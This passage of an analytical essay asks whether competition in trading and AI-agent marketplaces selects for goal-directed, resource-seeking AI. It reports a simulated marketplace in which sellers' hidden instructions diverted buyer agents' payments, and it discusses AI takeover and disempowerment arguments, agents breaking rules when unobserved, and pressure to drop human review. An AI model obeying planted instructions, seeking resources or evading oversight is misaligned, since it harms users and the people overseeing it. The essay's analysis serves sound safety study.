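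In this example, quick trading helps research instead of hurting it when the quick signal is right less than half of the time. If the report is right only 30 percent of the time, fast traders raise the price to $100.60, and the researcher's expected profit rises from 60 to 84 cents because there are more pricing mistakes to correct.

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, Weller (2018) looked for crowding out in American share prices around earnings announcements. If investors have done their research, much of the price change should come before the announcement. If a share rises by 4 percent and 3 percentage points of that come when the company reports, prices contained only 25 percent of the news beforehand. Across almost 55,000 share-quarter pairs, Weller found that prices contained 9 to 13 percent less of the news in advance for each standard deviation of additional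 algorithmic trading.

This is the best evidence that fast trading discourages slow research, but it covers research into company earnings over about a month. It doesn't show that trading firms spend less on their own research, and XTX, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities have since spent far more on computers. Their models mostly forecast seconds or minutes ahead, so even a forecast from an enormous network is a quick signal compared with a month spent studying a company's accounts, and it could make that study less profitable.

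## AI agents in other markets

Several writers on AI risk expect competition to turn AI tools that answer questions into systems that pursue goals and seek money, computing power and influence. If competition has this effect, the long competition among trading programs should already show signs of it. Newer markets where AI agents shop, negotiate and bid allow a more direct test.

### From tools to agents

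A tool AI calculates which action would best serve a purpose and shows the answer to a person, while an agent AI carries out the action itself. Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and lets the driver choose. He expected advanced AI to be tool AI by default and thought it would be far safer than agent AI.

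Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that tools will lose to agents wherever the two compete. The full argument, which different writers support at different points, has four premises:

1. Goal-directed systems perform better than tools.
2. Buyers or owners can tell that they do.
3. Competitors copy the better systems, or investors give their owners more money.
4. Nothing cheaper does as well.

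If all four are true, goal-directed systems will spread. This is worrying because money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so competition should also favour systems that seek them.

Gwern argues mainly for the first premise and uses trading as an example in three places. The first applies Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half of the time each decision takes, no improvement in the program can more than double the speed of decisions. Gwern also finds Knight Capital's loss unsurprising, because no fast-trading firm could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. Finally, Gwern writes that people want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than excellent advice on what to buy for a few microseconds.

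*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) supplies most of the third premise and the step to resource-seeking. Natural selection requires variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, partly because companies with less capable designs will copy better ones. Systems that gather resources or are inconvenient to switch off should then spread. Hendrycks mentions trading in this argument only as an example of existing use, writing that companies already use AI "for anything from advertising to trading securities".

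In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) treat the 2010 Flash Crash as a feedback loop among programs, though they accept later research that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash without causing it. In their view, competition forces firms to use trading programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, which makes it harder to react when something goes wrong. They suggest enforced pauses for other groups of interacting AI systems, modelled on the trading halt during the Flash Crash.

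In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues raise a similar worry without assuming that any AI seeks power. They argue that firms that insist on strict human oversight lose business to firms that delegate to AI, and that people gradually lose influence over the economy. They list trading among the few kinds of decision that people have already handed to algorithms, and suggest that financial markets might one day move too quickly for people to take part. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted.

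These writers use trading mainly to show that people are too slow to supervise it. That is a separate question from whether competition makes programs plan further ahead or seek resources.

### Acting alone and planning ahead

Trading firms took people out of individual decisions, as Amdahl's law predicts, because no one can approve each order when a rival can win the race by 46 microseconds. Knight's failure fits the law less well than Gwern suggests. Its staff had 45 minutes to disconnect the faulty router, and an automatic limit on orders could have stopped the losses while barely slowing trading.

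A program that snipes stale quotes counts as an agent by Karnofsky's definition because it sends its own orders, but it doesn't plan beyond the next one. Hudson River Trading's neural networks do far more computation, but separate code acts on their output, which makes them close to tools used by another program. Competition in trading has therefore favoured systems that act without people much more clearly than systems that plan.

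Gwern offers a short proof that agents must be at least as good as tools. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting helps. It also needs enough time to compute. In the simulated contests, GDX lost its lead over the simpler ZIP once the market no longer paused while GDX computed.

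The more persuasive part of Gwern's case is that a system that chooses its own actions can gather the data it most needs for learning. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. YouTube's recommendation system used to predict the next video a user would watch. YouTube replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning, which takes account of what each recommendation leads to later. The lead researcher called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

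Trading firms could also experiment to learn how rivals respond to their orders, but each experiment costs money, and the market may have changed by the time the program has learned anything. A Go program, by contrast, can play millions of practice games for only the cost of computing.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained over supplies without knowing everything about the other side. They recognised the structure of the problem but relied on robust rules of thumb. They took an average of 2.98 rounds to finish, while game theory predicted 1.25.

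Models also differ in how long they wait to trade. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that agents running a large Gemini model would trade when the best bid and offer were still about $0.50 apart, while those running a large GPT model mostly waited until the gap had almost closed. The GPT agents' behavior resembles that of Kaplan's program at Santa Fe, which did well only while other traders were willing to narrow the spread.

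### Language models that trade

Live trading ought to be a good test of the second premise, because everyone can see who made money. It also avoids a weakness of ordinary benchmarks that Ross describes in *Zero alpha*, which is that companies can train their models on the problems once they are public.

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six language models each traded crypto-assets with $10,000 of real money and identical prompts. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as finding out whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. News reports give different final balances for the losing models. The table shows the balances reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* and those implied by the profits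 and losses in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*.

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, Benzinga |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

Sixteen days are far too few to rank these models by skill. By the 4/S² rule, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9.6 to distinguish skill from luck in that time, more than twice the median for high-frequency firms in Chicago. The ranking was also unstable. According to ForkLog, DeepSeek was at one point up more than $13,000 but finished up $489. That fall was larger than the final gap of about $8,000 between the best and worst models.

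Trading more often did not clearly improve results. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38, and by Benzinga's figures Gemini lost almost twice as much. Nof1 found that in early runs the models traded too often and took small gains that fees erased. Suppose a model opens positions worth $20,000 and pays a fee of 0.05 percent to open each one and again to close it. Each trade then costs $20, so 238 trades cost $4,760 and 38 cost $760. But the models also differed in other ways. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini tended to bet on falling prices more than the others did, and that Claude rarely did.

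The contest also does not show whether more reasoning helps. A good test would run the same model in the same market at the same time with different limits on thinking time. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that Nof1 planned a second season in which models could think for longer but would also have web search, more data and the ability to take several steps. If results improved, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

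Later tests have had similar problems. According to a student paper, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a follow-up round gave eight models $10,000 each to trade US shares. In July 2026 the University of Hong Kong's business school published a test of language-model agents in live currency markets, and Alibaba's Qwen again made the largest profit (*Testing AI in the Real World*, 2026). A second win is some evidence of skill, but if six equally good models enter a contest, the previous winner has a one-in-six chance of winning again by luck.

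Testing across more markets is a better way to get evidence quickly. A model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 in each of 25 unrelated markets would have a combined ratio of 5, and the time needed to detect its skill would fall from four years to about two months. Many assets rise and fall together, though, so 25 of them rarely provide 25 independent tests. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuing live benchmark that covers several markets, because most earlier studies used limited periods and assets and unverified data. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) also used live data, because static tests lack the uncertainty of a real market.

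Testing language models on old prices can be misleading because the models may have been trained on news that reported which shares rose, a problem called lookahead bias. Live tests avoid this problem but take time, and developers usually release a new model before a slow trader could collect four years of results. ThinkAdvisor reports that trading arenas tend to be brief, perhaps because the models mostly lose money. Even Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that simply giving a language model money and letting it trade is "not a thing yet".

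Examinations are a quicker way to test models, but they measure a narrower set of abilities. The market maker Optiver gave language models the test it uses for interns and a mock assessment for traders with six months' experience. According to its *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, the models had learned the basics surprisingly well, including how to price simple scenarios and outline strategies, but still had gaps. Some trading jobs require knowing how to price an option, but that knowledge doesn't show that a model can find prices that other firms have got wrong.

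The second premise is therefore much weaker for language models that hold positions for days than for fast trading programs. A firm can identify a good fast program within weeks, but it may have to choose between language models before it has enough results to tell which is better.

### Answering first in Magentic Marketplace

When AI agents do the buying, the second premise depends on whether they can recognise a better offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. Some agents represented customers who wanted a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and others represented the businesses. One version of the market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

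A purchase worked like this:

1. The customer's agent searched a catalogue and chose which businesses to contact.
2. It exchanged messages with the businesses' agents about prices and requirements such as parking.
3. The businesses' agents sent proposals that listed items and prices.
4. The customer's agent accepted a proposal by paying.

The customer received value only if the purchase met every requirement. Bansal and colleagues set that value at twice the average price of the items, then subtracted the price paid. So if a meal usually cost $20, the customer gained $23 from a suitable one bought for $17, and lost $17 if it came without the required parking.

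When each agent received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Longer lists of search results lowered performance further. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. They fell by 44 percent for GPT-5, but the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning, so this figure is weak evidence of how it would perform with more.

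All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although the smallest gap they report is 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors. The figures compare proposals only by order of arrival, so they don't measure how much better or cheaper a late proposal would have to be to win, or how much quality a seller could give up for speed.

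Even the smallest gap would give sellers such as restaurants and builders a strong reason to race to answer first, as trading firms do. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. If a job brings in a profit of $100, answering first earns an average of $60 per request and answering third $13.30. The slow contractor should therefore be willing to spend up to $46.70 per request to move from third to first. Once all three have bought the same speed, each is first a third of the time, and the spending has gained them nothing.

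The cause is different, however, because stock exchanges rank orders by arrival under a formal rule, while these customers' agents failed to wait for other proposals. A buyer could tell its agent to collect proposals for a minute before comparing them, which would work like a batch auction without needing anyone else's agreement. Instructions do change what agents look for. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that telling agents to favour fast delivery when choosing among Amazon sellers reduced their attention to price.

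The models in Microsoft's test are now old, but similar problems have persisted. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), from October, found that AI shoppers were strongly biased towards whatever came first. It also measured each marketing cue's influence by the price premium it could offset, and the same method could be applied to answering first. *PriceBench* (2026) treats a model's choices as evidence of its preferences only if the model overcomes the first-proposal effect.

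Microsoft also tested false advertising in its market. Some businesses added invented awards or reviews to their descriptions, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the fake instructions often diverted all payments from GPT-4o and two smaller models. This supports Hendrycks's warning that competition can reward systems for appearing useful, since a seller that deceives weak buyers can grow without offering anything better.

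Neither the agents nor the market learned from past purchases, so no seller in the simulation became faster or more deceptive. The results show which behaviour would have been profitable, but not whether customers would have corrected their mistakes before sellers adopted it.

### Copying and cheaper substitutes

The third premise covers both copying and funding, which often conflict in trading. Copying a strategy usually reduces the profits that fund it, so firms keep their code secret. A system that finds errors in software doesn't have this problem, because its answers are just as useful to a customer when a thousand others have bought the same system. Its maker can sell identical copies at once, so a better design could spread much faster than a trading strategy does.

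Whether copying successful strategies favours selfish behaviour can depend on the AI model. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated game where everyone gained from cooperation but each player had an incentive to hold back. Later generations could inherit the strategies that had done best. Populations of Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations began at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60 percent.

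Cost matters to the fourth premise. Hendrycks includes efficiency and simplicity among the properties that help a system spread, and these can favour tools. Suppose a planning agent costs $2 per task and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a simple script costs 1 cent and succeeds 85 percent of the time. The agent's extra successes are worth 5 percent of the task's value on average, so competition favours the script unless the task is worth more than about $40. The researcher Eric Drexler, whom Gwern cites as an opponent, argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

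Cheaper computing would lower the $40 threshold and strengthen the fourth premise. Trading firms already buy a lot of computing power, but they use much of it to make forecasts rather than to give programs wider goals.

Trading provides even less support for the further claim that agents will seek resources. Managers give successful programs more capital without the programs having to seek it, and firms limit how much each program can buy. Where a firm did seek more capital and keep its profits, as Jane Street did, its owners made that decision.

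### What the market rewards

Five features of a market largely decide how far the trading record applies to it:

- **Arriving first.** If the earliest acceptable offer wins, sellers will spend on speed. The reward can come from an exchange's rules or from buyers who don't wait.
- **Time per decision.** A short deadline limits planning at the moment of action, although a system can still use answers prepared in advance.
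- **Noise.** The more luck affects each result, the longer it takes to find out which system is better.
- **Copying.** Some advantages disappear when rivals adopt them, while others remain useful to everyone.
- **Trust.** Customers who care how a supplier behaves can reject a system that gets good results by means they dislike.

The table compares the race for stale quotes with two other markets.

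| Feature | Stale-quote race | Advertising auction | Long software contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for arriving first | Almost everything | None before the deadline | Small |
| Time per decision | Microseconds | A fraction of a second | Minutes to days |
| Evidence needed to judge a system | Days of trading | Hundreds of thousands of auctions | Dozens of contracts, unless the customer can test the work |
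| Effect of copying | Firms spend more for the same income | Bidders' profits shrink | Prices fall, but the work stays useful |
| Role of trust | Very small | Small | Often decisive |

### An advertising auction

When someone opens a web page, advertisers' programs can bid for the space on it. If the auction stays open for 100 milliseconds and the highest bid wins, a bid that arrives after 5 milliseconds has no advantage over one that arrives after 90. Such an auction removes most of the value of speed, much as a batch auction does on a stock exchange.

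Forecasts are still valuable. Suppose half of the viewers are worth 6 cents each to an advertiser and half are worth 2 cents, and the best rival always bids 3 cents. A crude program that uses only the average value bids 4 cents every time. It wins every auction, pays 3 cents and makes an average of 1 cent. A better program that distinguishes the two groups bids 6 cents for the more valuable viewers and 2 cents for the rest. It wins only the more valuable half and makes 3 cents on each, or an average of 1.5 cents per auction.

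The advertiser can find this out quickly. If each sale brings in $40, the average viewer buys once in a thousand auctions. Results from single auctions are therefore extremely noisy, but about 450,000 auctions for each program would reveal the difference at two standard deviations. A large advertiser might reach that number within a day, so the second premise holds well here.

The fourth premise sets a tight limit on running costs, though. The better forecast adds half a cent per auction, so a model that costs a cent to run for each bid would lose money however well it planned. An advertiser also has to make its budget last all day, but a simple rule can do this by lowering every bid a little whenever spending runs ahead of schedule.

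Modelling rivals may be more useful when many automated bidders adjust to one another. In a second-price auction, a bidder should normally bid exactly what the ad space is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Paes Leme and others showing that automated bidders can fail to settle on those bids and instead keep changing them. A program that predicted the changes might profit from them, but only if the predictions cost less than the gain on each auction.

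Competition in advertising auctions is therefore likely to resemble competition among firms that trade on large predictive models more than the race for stale quotes. Bidders will probably put most of their sophistication into research and forecasts, and use a short program to place the bids.

### A six-month software contract

Suppose a company offers $300,000 for six months' work to replace its billing system. A supplier gains very little by answering an hour before its rivals, because the company cares about whether the new system works at the end.

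Planning and checking can be very profitable in work like this. If the job has 100 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of a mistake that would ruin the result, the chance of finishing without such a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the supplier's AI catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of success rises to about 90 percent. If the customer pays only for a working system, the checks add about $160,000 to the supplier's expected income, which would pay for a lot of computation.

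Customers find it harder to judge suppliers by their records. A customer would need results from about 40 contracts with each supplier to distinguish, at two standard deviations, one that succeeds 80 percent of the time from one that succeeds 60 percent of the time, and few companies buy that many billing systems. Customers can test the software during development, which gives much faster evidence, but tests may miss faults that appear only years later. So customers also rely on references and reputation.

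The need for customers' trust can limit resource-seeking by agents. An agent might finish sooner if it had access to the customer's bank accounts and every employee's files, but a supplier whose agent asks for less may still win the contract, because the customer bears the risk of that access for six months. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations. That would help only if customers learned of bad behaviour, and Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents that break rules when they are unlikely to get caught.

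Amdahl's law also means that human review takes up a larger share of the total time as agents get faster. If an agent works for five hours between decisions that need approval, a ten-minute review adds only about 3 percent to the time, so the customer can keep a person in charge with little delay. If a faster agent does the same work in ten minutes, the review doubles the time, and the pressure to drop it is much stronger. Labs also have commercial reasons to build systems that need less supervision, because users want them, as *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues on the website If Anyone Builds It.

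Long contracts therefore support at least the first premise of the argument for goal-directed AI better than fast trading does. But they don't require one agent with broad goals. Several narrow tools, automatic tests and a human project manager might together catch the same mistakes, and the outcome would then depend on which arrangement cost less.

### Is finance too unusual?

A critic could object that finance is a poor guide to other markets. Much short-term trading moves money from one trader to another, while a software supplier creates something its customer can use. Traders on an exchange seldom choose whom they deal with. Their advantages shrink when rivals copy them, and microseconds matter in almost no other business. Trading programs might therefore stay narrow for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

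These differences are a good reason not to apply conclusions about trading directly to other markets. But they can be examined one at a time, and some vary within finance. Racing to trade on a stale quote favors different systems than trading on a forecast that stays useful for ten minutes, even in the same share. Speed also gave restaurants a large advantage in Microsoft's simulation, which had no order book or rule about arrival times.

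Finance is also a demanding test of the claim that competition for profit is enough to produce goal-directed programs. Fast trading firms measure success in money, get results within days and can switch off a failing program at once. If such strong selection were enough, it should have produced trading programs with wider goals. But in the known cases, the programs are narrow and people at the firms set the goals.

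The critic's best answer is that engineers couldn't build general-purpose planners for most of the past thirty years, so competition couldn't have selected them. Their absence from the older record is therefore weak evidence about what firms will use now. Firms have also owned their trading programs and controlled the programs' money. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems could effectively own themselves. A system that kept its own profits and chose how to spend them would face different selection pressures from a trading program whose manager can withdraw its capital overnight.
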